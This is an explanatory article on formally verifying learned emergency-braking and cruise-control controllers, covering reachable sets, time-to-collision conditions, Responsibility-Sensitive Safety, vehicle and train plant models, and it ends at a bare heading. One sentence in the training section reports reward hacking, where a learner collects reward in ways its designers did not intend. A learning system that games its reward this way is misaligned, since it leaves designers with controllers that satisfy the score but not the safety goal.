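# Formal verification of learned controllers for safety-critical braking

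## What is a learned brake controller, and what does it mean to verify one?

An automatic emergency braking system monitors the road ahead of a car and applies the brakes when a collision is imminent. Its controller is a function that takes the measured distance to an obstacle and the car's speed and returns a brake command, many times a second. Engineers have traditionally written this function by hand as a set of rules. A learned controller is trained instead, usually as a neural network that improves by trial and error in a simulator. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement in every case the requirement covers. For a learned brake controller, the requirement is roughly that the car never hits an obstacle that braking could have avoided, and the proof covers the controller together with a mathematical model of the car.

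Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, trained such a controller in CARLA, an open driving simulator. In one run, the car is travelling at 25.55 m/s (92 km/h) when it detects a stationary vehicle 97.3 m ahead, and a small neural network takes over the brakes. Every fifteenth of a second, the network receives the distance and speed and returns a brake command between zero and one. After 128 steps, about 8.5 seconds, the car stops 1.88 m short of the obstacle. The average deceleration is a mild 3 m/s². The team estimates that full braking would have stopped the car in about 26 m, so there was plenty of room to brake gradually.

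The network has two hidden layers, of 50 and 30 units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, written max(0, x). Such a unit is called a rectified linear unit, and a network of them a ReLU network. The controller has 1,711 weights and constants in total, none of them chosen by an engineer. Since every unit either outputs zero or passes its sum on unchanged, the network is linear on each of many regions of its input space. Each linear piece is easy to calculate with, but verification is difficult because there can be so many of them.

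### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning set those numbers. *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah, 2026) describes the general scheme for a brake controller that works from camera images. The same scheme applies to one that works from distance and speed. At each step the learner observes the state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the controller to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a little below one, makes later rewards count for less.

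What the network learns then depends on the reward. Tran and colleagues give no reward while the car is braking. A collision brings a penalty proportional to the force of the impact, and a stop more than 5 m from the obstacle brings one that grows with the remaining distance. During 1,000 simulated approaches, starting at 90 to 100 km/h, the network settled on braking that avoids both penalties, without being given examples of correct braking. *Drowsiness-Aware Adaptive Autonomous Braking System based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prefers reinforcement learning to supervised learning for this reason, because the learner discovers behaviour by interacting with its environment.

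Full braking is a simple rule, but a car that brakes hard at every pedestrian on the pavement is of little use. This is part of the reason to learn a brake controller instead. In an early example, *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017) argued that hand-written rules, which prescribe a protocol for each situation, cannot cover every situation on real roads. They wanted braking that came neither too early nor too late. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, mention passenger comfort and energy efficiency, which are hard to write as rules but easy to put into a reward. Comfort can also distinguish controllers that all avoid collisions. In the emergency-braking tests of *Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control* (2026), every method finished without a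 collision, but the proposed one had roughly half the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, of the best alternative (47.9 against 90.3).

However, penalizing collisions in the reward does not rule them out. In the scheme published by Chae and colleagues, a collision carries a penalty of a little over 100 points. The penalty for shedding 1 m/s of speed is about 2.6 points when the pedestrian is 50 m away and about 0.13 at 5 m, which discourages early braking. A controller that hit the pedestrian in one episode out of a thousand would lose only about 0.1 points per episode on average from those collisions, less than the penalty for slowing by 1 m/s at close range. Collisions were also so infrequent in training that learning remained unstable until the team added a separate "trauma memory" of collision events and replayed ten of them alongside every 32 ordinary experiences.

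Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, conclude that optimising a reward through experience gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller. The reward may also be the wrong one. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, list reward hacking, where a learner collects reward in ways its designers did not intend, among the reasons learned robot controllers misbehave.

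### Test drives and proofs

Testing is the obvious remedy. Chae and colleagues ran their controller through 10,000 simulated trials at each of several values of the time-to-collision, which is the time until impact if the vehicle keeps its present acceleration. The car never hit the pedestrian in trials above 1.5 seconds. Some trials below that ended in a collision, which the team traced to cars already travelling too fast for full braking to prevent it.

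Zero failures in 10,000 independent trials is a good result, but it is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about three in 10,000. Even that bound applies only to situations that arise in the same way as the tests did, with the same spread of speeds and the same model of a pedestrian. Testers can also search for failures deliberately, which Manganaris and colleagues call falsification, but as they point out, a search that finds no failures provides no guarantee. Neither method can try every starting speed, since there are infinitely many between any two.

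A proof can cover infinitely many drives at once. Tran and colleagues, for example, ask whether the car still has time for a full stop at each of the next 60 steps, for every starting distance from 97 to 97.5 m and every starting speed from 25.2 to 25.5 m/s. These ranges are narrow, but a positive answer covers every drive that starts within them. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) add in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* that verification can uncover unsafe behaviour that experiments miss, for instance because the simulator has limitations.

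### Controller and plant as one system

To reason about all those drives at once, one needs a mathematical model of whatever the controller acts on: the vehicle, its brakes and any vehicle ahead. Control engineers call this the plant. For the emergency stop, Tran and colleagues use a plant with two state variables, the distance d and the speed v, and two update rules for each step of 1/15 s:

d_next = d − v/15

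v_next = v + u/15

Here u is the acceleration that the brake command produces, negative when the car slows. If the current state is 97.3 m and 25.55 m/s and u = −3 m/s², the next state is 95.6 m and 25.35 m/s. The controller receives these two numbers and returns a new command, which the plant turns into another state. The controller and plant repeat this exchange at every step, and together they form the closed loop.

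Adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another at a safe distance, is the other standard test problem in this field besides emergency braking, and it has a larger plant. Tran and colleagues model each car with a position, a speed and an acceleration, making six variables in all. In their scenario, the two cars are travelling at 30 to 32 m/s when the one in front suddenly slows. For the next five seconds, the learned controller must keep a gap of at least 10 m plus the distance the following car would cover in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, or 52 m at 30 m/s. Teuber and colleagues use a simpler version, in which the lead car drives at constant speed and the gap must only stay above zero. Unlike an emergency stop, which is over once the car stands still, following another car has no natural end, and Teuber and colleagues insist that its safety must not depend on the length of the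 trip.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) formally sets out what must be specified before a question about safety has a definite answer. This includes the set of starting states, the plant's equations, the disturbances allowed, the controller, the time step, the states that count as unsafe, and the horizon, which is the number of control steps or the time that the proof covers. Sixty steps of 1/15 s make four seconds, less than half of the 8.5-second stop described above, so a proof over that horizon does not show what the controller does in the last metres.

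Let X₀ be the set of starting states, π the controller and f the plant's update rule. After one step, the closed loop can be in any state in X₁ = {f(x, π(x)) : x in X₀}. Applying the same rule to X₁ gives X₂, and so on. Together these sets form the reachable set, which contains all the states the closed loop can enter from X₀. If the reachable set contains no unsafe state, no drive that starts in X₀ ends in a collision within the horizon.

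Exact reachable sets take a lot of computation, because each step can split one set into several along the edges of the network's linear regions. Most verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a larger and simpler set that contains the reachable set, such as a rectangular box of distances and speeds. If the box contains no unsafe state, neither does the reachable set. Kresse and colleagues call a controller "certified safe" to a given horizon if its over-approximated sets contain no unsafe state up to that horizon. They also include the states between two commands, which matters for a car that covers 1.7 m in a fifteenth of a second.

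A method of this sort is sound, meaning it never declares an unsafe system safe. It is generally not complete. A complete method proves every safe system safe and never reports a false violation, but an oversized box can leave a safe system unproved. Better engineering cannot remove this gap in general. Kresse and colleagues recall an old result that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, so no algorithm can answer every such question. Narrower questions are more tractable, and Teuber and colleagues have a procedure that is both sound and complete for a large class of properties of ReLU networks on their own.

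### Safe, unsafe and unknown

A verifier returns one of three answers. "Safe" means the over-approximation contains no unsafe state up to the horizon. "Unsafe" means the verifier has established a real violation. "Unknown", which Tran and colleagues call "uncertain", means the verifier has established neither safety nor a violation.

Suppose that, for some range of starting states, a car actually stops between 1.5 and 2.2 m short of the obstacle, but the over-approximation places the stopping point between 3 m short of the obstacle and 0.3 m past it. Every actual drive is safe, but the verdict is still "unknown". *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls such a range of starting states loose and distinguishes it from a mixed range, where some starts satisfy the requirement and others violate it, so no single verdict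 is right for all of them. In both cases, the usual response is to split the range and verify each part separately.

Tran and colleagues ran into this problem with adaptive cruise control. For three of their four controllers, the verifier returned "uncertain" for some lead-car starting positions between 90 and 100 m. In random simulations, they found no violations for any controller when the lead car started between 70 and 110 m, and found violations only between 65 and 70 m. The simulations suggest that much of the uncertainty came from the over-approximation, though by the argument above they cannot prove it.

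Researchers also differ on when to call a range of starting states "unsafe". Geng and colleagues label a range as violating only if every start in it breaks the requirement. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) marks a whole range as falsified after one confirmed unsafe trajectory, although the range may also contain safe starts. The second convention is cautious because it can make the region proven safe too small but never too large.

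### Why checking the network alone is not enough

Open-loop verification examines only the network, and proves that certain inputs always lead to certain outputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on a yearly contest between verification tools, gives the correct classification of noisy images as an example. It contrasts this with closed-loop verification, where the network might be controlling a car that has to keep a safe distance over some period of time.

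A plausible open-loop property for a brake controller is that the network commands full braking whenever the obstacle is less than 10 m away. A network could satisfy this property and still crash the car. Tran and colleagues estimate that a full stop from 20 m/s takes about 16 m, so a car still moving at that speed 10 m from the obstacle will hit it whatever the network does next. The mistake happened earlier, when each individual command may have looked harmless. Kresse and colleagues call the states from which a violation is no longer avoidable the losing set, and stress that the action that led there can come many steps before the collision.

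*Vancomycert* (2026), a study of automated drug dosing, also states that tools that verify a network in isolation cannot establish that a closed-loop system stays safe over time. Teuber and colleagues use an open-loop check, but they first derive the property to be checked from a separate proof that accounts for the physics of the car's motion.

### Research controllers and production cars

The controllers in these studies are small and run in simulation. Tran and colleagues' emergency braking network has 80 hidden units, and their largest cruise controller has 200. Geng and colleagues verify a compact image-based network on a simplified braking model, using a second network to simulate the camera. Manganaris and colleagues survey the wider field and find that methods that compute reachable sets step by step have succeeded mostly in small simulated settings, such as quadrotors and simplified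 cars.

Carmakers have disclosed little about how their systems decide to brake. In July 2024 the Chinese manufacturer Nio began rolling out what it called the industry's first emergency braking function with end-to-end technology, which it said learns from human driving experience, according to CnEVPost's *Nio Brings Enhanced AEB Function Based on End-to-end Tech to Its Cars* (2024). That sounds more like imitation of drivers than learning from reward, and it leaves open whether the network sets the brake force or only helps to decide when to brake. Its competitor Li Auto had chosen hand-written logic for the braking decision. In 42how's *A Laser-based AEB System*, Yang Jie argues that a neural network would do essentially no better in the two or three seconds before an accident. Teslarati reported that Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, has described a single trained network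 that runs from sensor inputs to controls, but he was speaking of driving in general. These descriptions show that learning has reached production cars, but they don't establish that any car on sale today makes its emergency stops with a control law trained by reinforcement learning.

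## How is the requirement to stop in time written as a checkable property?

Before a verifier can check that a car stops in time, someone has to turn the requirement into an inequality between quantities that the plant contains. The starting point is the stopping distance. Suppose an obstacle appears when the car is travelling at speed v, the brakes take effect after a reaction time T, and the car then slows at a constant rate b. It covers vT during the reaction time. Braking lasts v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2b). In total the car needs

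vT + v²/(2b)

At 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a reaction time of half a second, the first term is 12.5 m. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, the second term is 39.1 m and the total is 51.6 m. At 4 m/s², the second term doubles and the total rises to 90.6 m. *Hermes Seal* (2026), a proposal for cars to prove cryptographically that they are keeping a safe distance, gives an example at a lower speed. A car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph with a reaction time of one second needs 25.6 m, of which 13.4 m is reaction distance. The remaining 12.2 m corresponds to braking at about 7.4 m/s².

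The value of b matters a great deal, and a proof cannot correct a bad one. Tran and colleagues fitted b to the full braking of a simulated car and found that stopping from speed v takes about v/12.5 seconds, and therefore v²/25 metres. This implies a deceleration of 12.5 m/s², which is greater than gravitational acceleration and rarely achieved with ordinary tyres. At that deceleration, a car travelling at 25 m/s stops in 25 m, compared with 39 m at 8 m/s².

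### When braking comes too late

For a stationary obstacle at distance d, and brakes that respond at once, the losing set consists of all states with

d < v²/(2b)

Tran and colleagues leave the losing set, the states from which even full braking cannot prevent a collision, out of their verification problem because no braking controller can do better than full braking. By their figures, a car at 35 m/s, the highest speed they consider, is in this set once it is within 49 m of the obstacle.

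Requiring the distance to stay above zero correctly describes a safe drive, but it is too weak a test for choosing the next action. Suppose a car that can brake at 10 m/s² is travelling at 20 m/s, 21 m from an obstacle. It needs 20 m to stop. If the controller waits a tenth of a second before braking, the car is 19 m away and has entered the losing set. Even under full braking, it will hit the obstacle about a second and a half later at 4.5 m/s. A controller that checked only whether the distance would be above zero after its next command would have allowed the wait.

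### Three ways to constrain the next action

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares several remedies on an emergency-braking problem with these brakes and a command every 0.1 s. The reward penalises the square of the deceleration, so braking less earns a higher reward. The paper tests each constraint on a learned controller and on a model predictive controller, which plans a few steps ahead by optimisation, carries out the first command and then plans again.

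The simplest remedy is a pointwise constraint requiring the distance to be non-negative at each of the next n predicted steps. With a small n, the predictive controller sometimes crashed from states where full braking would have prevented a crash. With n = 10, a look-ahead of one second, it stayed safe from almost every state outside the losing set. But the look-ahead must grow with speed because a full stop from 20 m/s takes about 20 steps.

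The other constraints avoid the long look-ahead by working with a margin, the distance that would be left over after a full stop:

M = d − v²/20

The Hamilton-Jacobi constraint requires M to be non-negative now and after the next step. It is named after a branch of control theory in which a state's score is the worst value of the constraint on its future trajectory. Under full braking, the worst value occurs when the car has stopped, and the score equals the margin with its sign reversed. The controller can therefore account for the whole braking trajectory by calculating a single number from the current distance and speed.

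A control barrier function also keeps the margin non-negative, but limits how quickly it may shrink. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, the margin may fall by at most a tenth per step:

M_next ≥ 0.9 M

They also vary the coefficient of v². A coefficient of 1/20 matches the car's real brakes, while 1/2 is equivalent to assuming the car can decelerate at only 1 m/s². With the larger coefficient, the safe region shrinks and the controller slows the car immediately.

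When the coefficient is 1/20, the barrier and Hamilton-Jacobi constraints describe the same safe region, but the barrier constraint makes the car slow down earlier. A car coasting at 10 m/s needs 5 m to stop and uses up 1 m of margin per step. The Hamilton-Jacobi constraint lets it coast until the margin is 1 m, which is 6 m from the obstacle. The barrier constraint lets each step use at most a tenth of the margin, so the car must start slowing when the margin is 10 m, which is 15 m from the obstacle. Yang and colleagues saw the same difference in their simulations, where the barrier controllers slowed down well before the edge of the safe region. The Hamilton-Jacobi constraint is the least restrictive, but a controller that brakes as late as it allows has no room for error.

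A constraint of this kind is useful only if some permitted action always exists. Yang and colleagues say that they chose the one-tenth limit empirically and did not verify that such an action always exists. Under their update rules, this condition fails close to the boundary. The formula for the margin assumes continuous motion, but the plant moves the car in steps, using the speed at the start of each step, so every step of full braking reduces the margin by 5 cm. Once the margin is below 50 cm, even full braking breaks the one-tenth limit, and below 5 cm it also breaks the Hamilton-Jacobi constraint. The error is small, but a verifier would report it as a violation. Adding half a step of travel, v/20, to the braking distance removes all but about a centimetre of the error.

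The learned controllers needed a lot of training to use nearly all of the safe region. After 10 iterations, fast approaches under the ten-step pointwise constraint still ended in collisions. After 10,000 iterations, the controller stayed safe from nearly every state outside the losing set.

### Time-to-collision

Tran and colleagues write their requirement in terms of time instead. The time-to-collision (TTC) is the smallest positive t that solves

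d = vt + at²/2

where a is the present acceleration, negative when the car is braking. They require it to exceed τ(v), the time that full braking would take to stop the car, at every step up to the horizon.

The TTC is awkward to compute with. It has no finite value if the car is standing still or will stop short of the obstacle, and the formula for t divides by a, which is zero when the car is coasting. The team therefore uses the inverse:

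- 1/TTC = v/d if a = 0
- 1/TTC = −a/(v − √(v² + 2ad)) if a ≠ 0 and the car would reach the obstacle
- 1/TTC = 0 if the car would stop first, which is the case when v² + 2ad < 0

A higher value means a more urgent situation, and the requirement becomes 1/TTC < 1/τ(v).

This condition keeps the car out of the losing set. Suppose the car is braking at a rate u, somewhere between zero and the full 12.5 m/s². If its TTC exceeds τ(v), then it will not have reached the obstacle after τ(v) seconds at its present deceleration. With τ(v) = v/12.5, this means

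d > vτ − uτ²/2 = (v²/12.5)(1 − u/25)

Under full braking, u = 12.5 and the right-hand side is v²/25, the stopping distance. It grows as braking gets gentler, reaching v²/12.5, twice the stopping distance, when the car coasts (u = 0). At 25 m/s, the condition requires more than 25 m under full braking, 44 m when braking at 3 m/s² and 50 m when coasting.

The TTC condition thus depends on the current command as well as the state. A car coasting at 25 m/s, 40 m from the obstacle, violates it, although by the same figures full braking would stop the car with 15 m to spare, so a violation does not prove that the car will crash.

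In return, the condition makes a proof over a limited horizon more informative. If it holds at the last step, full braking from there would still stop the car in time, whereas a car that has only kept its distance above zero may be about to hit the obstacle. The condition does not show that the network would actually brake.

### Following a moving car

Time-to-collision (TTC) is less useful for following another car. If two cars drive 2 m apart at a constant 25 m/s, the gap isn't closing, so the TTC is infinite, but the rear car will crash if the front car brakes hard. Conditions for car following instead compare the positions where the two cars would stop.

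Suppose the lead car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², so it can stop in 25 m. The follower, travelling at 25 m/s with a reaction time of half a second, needs 51.6 m if it also brakes at 8 m/s², so the gap must be at least 26.6 m. If the follower can only be sure of braking at 5 m/s², it needs 75 m, and the gap must be at least 50 m.

Prebet and colleagues turn this comparison into a control envelope, a rule that states every action that is safe in each state without choosing among them. Their controller runs at least once every T seconds, at irregular intervals, so an acceleration a that it chooses now may stay in force for that long. The follower can always brake at a rate of at least b, and sometimes harder. The lead car may brake at any moment, as hard as any car in the model can. An acceleration is safe if the follower's stopping point is more than a car length behind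 the lead car's. How the rule calculates the follower's stopping distance depends on the command:

- If the follower is braking at b or harder, the distance is v²/(2b). The rule gives no credit for harder braking, because the car cannot count on it to last.
- If the follower is braking more gently than b but will stop before the next control cycle, the rule uses its actual deceleration, since the car needs no further command to stop.
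- If the follower will still be moving at the next cycle, because it is coasting, accelerating or braking only gently, the rule adds a correction for the distance it covers in the meantime.

The correction follows from the stopping-distance formula. By the next cycle the follower has covered s = vT + aT²/2 and its speed is v + aT. It can then brake at b, which takes another (v + aT)²/(2b). Since (v + aT)² = v² + 2as, the total is

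v²/(2b) + (1 + a/b)s

and the second term is the correction. For a coasting car it is simply vT, the reaction distance. The table applies the rule to the two cars above, with b = 5 m/s² and T = 0.5 s. The gap is measured from bumper to bumper.

| Follower's command | Correction | Gap must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² or harder | none | 37.5 m |
| Brake at 3 m/s² | 4.9 m | 42.4 m |
| Coast | 12.5 m | 50.0 m |
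| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 17.9 m | 55.4 m |

At a gap of 45 m, for instance, the follower may brake at 3 m/s² but may not coast. If its chosen acceleration fails the test, it must brake at b or harder. The starting gap must satisfy the braking condition in the first row, since with a smaller gap the car could not be guaranteed to avoid a crash. Prebet and colleagues proved that, in their model, a car obeying this rule never collides with the car ahead. They also give a mirror-image condition for a car approaching from behind, in which accelerating away replaces braking.

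### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known rule of this type is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, which tries to express drivers' legal duty of care to one another in mathematics. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident, given reasonable assumptions about what others will do. They argue that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if other drivers steer into it.

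For two cars travelling in the same direction, the rule assumes that the lead car brakes as hard as it can, at b_lead, while the follower accelerates at its maximum rate A for the whole response time T and only then brakes at b. The safe distance is

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b) − v_lead²/(2b_lead)

or zero if this is negative. With no acceleration and a stationary obstacle, it reduces to the stopping distance at the start of this section. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the logic of the rule, quotes example values of T = 0.3 s, A = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and b_lead = 8 m/s². With these, a car at 25 m/s behind one at 20 m/s must keep a gap of 64.5 m. Much of that comes from the low value of b, which Hasuo interprets as the hardest braking that is still comfortable.

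When the gap falls below the safe distance, the follower must carry out the RSS "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than A during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that this prevents rear-end collisions, because the gap always becomes unsafe before a crash and the response begins as soon as it does. With several cars nearby, the controller computes an acceleration limit for each one and applies the strictest.

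The RSS distance equals the corrected distance of Prebet and colleagues when the follower accelerates as hard as it can. Their distance is shorter in other cases, because it uses the acceleration the controller has actually chosen. For the cars in the table, if the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s², RSS requires 55.4 m whatever the follower is doing, while their rule lets a coasting follower come within about 50 m.

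Comparing only the stopping points can miss a collision that happens while both cars are still moving. Suppose the follower brakes at 8 m/s² from 25 m/s, with no delay, behind a lead car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s. The follower stops in 39 m and the lead car in 50 m, so by this comparison they need no gap. But the follower starts out faster and closes in by 3.1 m before their speeds are equal, so the cars collide if the initial gap is 2 m. Hasuo stresses that the RSS proof therefore depends on the follower's assumed braking being weaker than the lead car's. Under that assumption, the gap is smallest either at the outset or when the follower comes to rest, so the proof only has to check those two moments.

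The guarantee also depends on the lead car braking no harder than b_lead. If the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops from 20 m/s in 20 m instead of 25 m, and a follower at exactly the required distance is 5 m short. A higher b_lead would cover more cars but lengthen every gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that, in the extreme, the follower has to treat every car ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set these values.

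### Machine-checked versions

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep a safe distance but does not define how large that distance is. *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi and Immler, 2020) provides a formally proved definition and programs that check whether a vehicle complies with it.

The original RSS proofs were written by hand, and Hasuo warned that people could easily make errors in such proofs for more complex driving scenarios. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) then used the proof assistant KeYmaera X to check the rule for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other head-on. They also proved that the required distance is the smallest possible, since with any shorter starting gap, some behaviour that the rule allows leads to a collision.

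The RSS distance is minimal if the follower accelerates for the whole response time and then brakes no harder than b. Most cars can do better than that, so *ScenePilot* (2026) is also right to describe RSS distances as intentionally conservative. *ScenePilot* generates dangerous scenarios for testing self-driving cars, and it replaces the RSS distances with ones based on the vehicles' physical limits because a test designer wants to know where a crash becomes unavoidable. A manufacturer offering a guarantee may prefer to stay well clear of that point.

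*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) expresses RSS in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and omits the equations of motion by design. Its formalisation can be used to work out what the rules imply for a car's planning, but it doesn't yield the distance inequality that a brake controller needs.

### What a safety condition leaves out

A parked car satisfies all these conditions, as does one that stops 60 m short of every obstacle. Tran and colleagues used a training reward that penalised stopping more than 5 m away, but the TTC condition they verified does not rule this out. A verifier could check for early stops by adding the states with v = 0 and d > 5 m to the unsafe set. But a car that crept forward without ever stopping would still pass. Excluding it requires a proof that the car eventually stops, which is a different type of property because no single state can violate it.

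Needless braking is harder to express. A specification could limit the brake command whenever the margin is large, which would rule out hard braking for a distant obstacle. This would not cover braking for an obstacle that does not exist, because the plant model for an emergency stop always contains one. A requirement that covers this case has to include the sensors as well.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who designed RSS, require its rules to be useful as well as sound, since an overly defensive car would confuse other drivers and hold up traffic. Even so, Hasuo observes that proper responses can be harsh, and that following the rules can reduce comfort, progress and fuel efficiency. He suggests allowing manoeuvres other than braking. A car that may also swerve can avoid some crashes that braking alone would not prevent, and the distance it must keep is shorter.

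Safety conditions also do not measure how hard the car hits when a crash is unavoidable. From 25 m/s and 30 m away, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² hits the obstacle at 12 m/s, and a car that does not brake hits it at 25 m/s. Both drives violate the property equally, although the second is much worse for the occupants. The margin would be a better measure. When it is negative, its size is the number of metres by which the car fails to stop, and multiplying that by 2b gives the square of the impact speed under full braking. Yang and colleagues use this in training. In states where the constraint can no longer hold, their learning method minimises the shortfall instead of maximising the reward. Tran and colleagues penalise the force of the impact for a similar purpose. But Tran and colleagues exclude the losing set from verification, and Prebet and colleagues exclude starting states in which the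 car cannot be sure of stopping, so neither proof covers what the controller does in a crash it cannot prevent.

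## What model of the vehicle does the proof rely on?

The stopping distance v²/(2b) assumes that the car can always brake at a constant deceleration b. Real deceleration depends on the tyres, the road, the load and the condition of the brakes, and a proof accounts for these only to the extent that the plant (the model of the vehicle) does. The plants researchers have used range from two update rules to a model of a freight train with five forces acting on it.

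### Distance, speed and lag

Tran and colleagues' emergency-braking model has only two variables, distance and speed, and both update rules are linear, which makes reachable sets easier to calculate. The rules take an acceleration u as input rather than a brake command, so the team trained a second neural network, with 80 units, to convert brake commands into accelerations. Any proof about this closed loop depends on that network modeling the brakes accurately.

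The acceleration in this plant also changes the moment the command does. The team's cruise-control plant is more realistic in this respect. Each of its two cars follows

x′ = v

v′ = γ

γ′ = −2γ + 2a − 0.0001v²

where a prime denotes a rate of change, x is the position, v the speed, a the commanded acceleration and γ the actual one. The terms −2γ + 2a make γ approach a gradually, closing 63% of the remaining gap every half-second. If a coasting car receives a command to brake at 8 m/s², it is slowing at 5.1 m/s² after half a second and at 6.9 m/s² after a full second. Ignoring drag, a stop from 25 m/s then takes 50.6 m instead of 39.1 m. This is almost as long as if the brakes had done nothing for half a second and then worked fully. The v² term behaves like air resistance and is tiny, adding about 0.045 m/s² of deceleration at 30 m/s.

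The model can safely leave out drag, because drag makes the real car stop in a shorter distance than the model predicts. Lag lengthens the stop, so if the model omits it, the proof may certify a car that crashes.

### Two cars with varying brakes

Prebet and colleagues model a follower and a lead car in continuous time, which also covers the moments between control steps:

x′ = v, v′ = a

x_lead′ = v_lead, v_lead′ = a_lead

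A clock limits the time between the follower's control decisions to at most T. Speeds stay between zero and a common maximum. When a braking car comes to rest, the plant resets the car's acceleration to zero, since the car would otherwise start to reverse.

Accelerations are constant between decisions, but the follower's braking rate can change from one control cycle to the next, for example from 6 to 8 m/s², as long as it never falls below the guaranteed rate b. A low enough b can represent worn pads, a heavy load or a wet road, but not brakes that respond slowly, because the modelled deceleration still begins at once.

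### Tyres, hills, load and heat

The grip between tyre and road limits how large b can be. Brakes slow the wheels, and the car slows only because a braked wheel turns more slowly than the road passes beneath it, so that the tyre drags on the surface. Engineers measure this difference as the slip λ, which is 0 for a freely rolling wheel and 1 for a locked one. For a wheel of radius r that carries a mass m and spins at a rate ω, the standard equations are

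λ = (v − rω)/v

v′ = −μ(λ)g

Jω′ = rμ(λ)mg − τ

Here τ is the brake torque, J is the wheel's moment of inertia, g is gravitational acceleration and μ(λ) is the friction coefficient. On dry asphalt, μ typically rises steeply to a peak of about 0.9 at 10 to 20% slip, then falls to perhaps 0.7 when the wheel locks.

Below the friction peak, deceleration is almost proportional to brake torque, because the wheel settles at the slip where the torque from road friction balances the brake torque. With m = 400 kg and r = 0.3 m, a torque of 530 N m gives 4.4 m/s² and 1,060 N m gives 8.8 m/s². With a little more torque, friction can't balance the brake at any slip, so the wheel locks within a fraction of a second and the deceleration drops to 6.9 m/s². Braking harder therefore lengthens the stop from 25 m/s from 35 m to 46 m. On a wet road where μ peaks at 0.5, the wheel already locks at about 590 N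 m.

The control envelopes and RSS both assume that braking harder is always at least as safe. This assumption is undermined when hard braking pushes wheel slip past the point where the friction coefficient μ peaks, because friction then falls. Anti-lock brakes largely restore the assumption by holding slip near that point, and they are the best justification for a constant braking deceleration b. The value of b is then roughly the peak of μ times g, which is about 9 m/s² on dry asphalt and 1 m/s² on ice.

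Slopes, load and heat change b further:

- A 5% descent takes 0.49 m/s² off the deceleration. At 8 m/s² on the flat, the stop from 25 m/s lengthens from 39.1 to 41.6 m.
- A quarter more mass reduces the deceleration from a given torque by a fifth. Full braking suffers less, since the extra weight also presses the tyres harder onto the road.
- Repeated hard braking heats the brakes and weakens them, which engineers call fade. The deceleration then depends on how the car braked earlier, which distance and speed do not record. A plant needs the brake temperature as another variable, or a b low enough for hot brakes.

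### How long a freight train takes to brake

The most detailed verified braking models are of freight trains. Their air brakes respond to a pressure change that travels along a pipe from the locomotive, so the last car brakes much later than the first. Mitsch, Gario and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Train Control with Air Pressure Brakes*, use a formula from the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) for the number of seconds until the brakes reach full force. For a train L metres long, it is

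12.2 + 0.051L + 0.000003L²

This comes to 24 seconds for a train of 10 cars and 107 seconds for one of 100.

The team proved controllers safe for two plants, using KeYmaera X. In the simpler plant, the air brakes have no effect until this time has passed and then work fully. In the more accurate one, the braking force grows steadily. If the deceleration grows by j every second, a slow train stops after √(2v/j) seconds, before the brakes reach full force. It has then covered

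(2/3)v√(2v/j)

which is two-thirds of the distance it would have covered at its original speed. A faster train reaches full force first and needs a longer formula.

KeYmaera X also revealed an easy mistake, which is to reserve only enough stopping distance for a braking train's lower speed at the next control cycle. It found a counterexample because the train is moving faster until then and needs more room to stop.

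Assuming that the brakes have no effect until they reach full force is safe, but it lengthens the calculated stopping distance. For a loaded 100-car train at 97 km/h, Mitsch and colleagues calculated 5,520 m with this simpler model and 4,020 m with the accurate one. The 1,500 m difference is about five times the 305 m by which the FRA's performance target allows such a train to stop short.

These distances appear to contain a unit error. A loaded car weighs 119 tonnes and brakes with a force of 159 kN, which gives 1.33 m/s², but the published distances correspond to 0.136 m/s², the result of dividing pounds-force by pounds without converting to m/s². At 1.33 m/s², the same formulas give about 3,140 m and 1,180 m, so the simpler plant compares even worse. The error does not affect the proofs, which hold for any positive mass and force, but a correct rule still gives a wrong distance if its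 inputs are wrong.

The simpler plant takes less work to verify. Its proof took 35,740 steps, most of them automated. The proof for the accurate plant took 59,998 steps, and the team had to simplify the arithmetic by hand before the prover could finish.

### Slope, curvature and resistance

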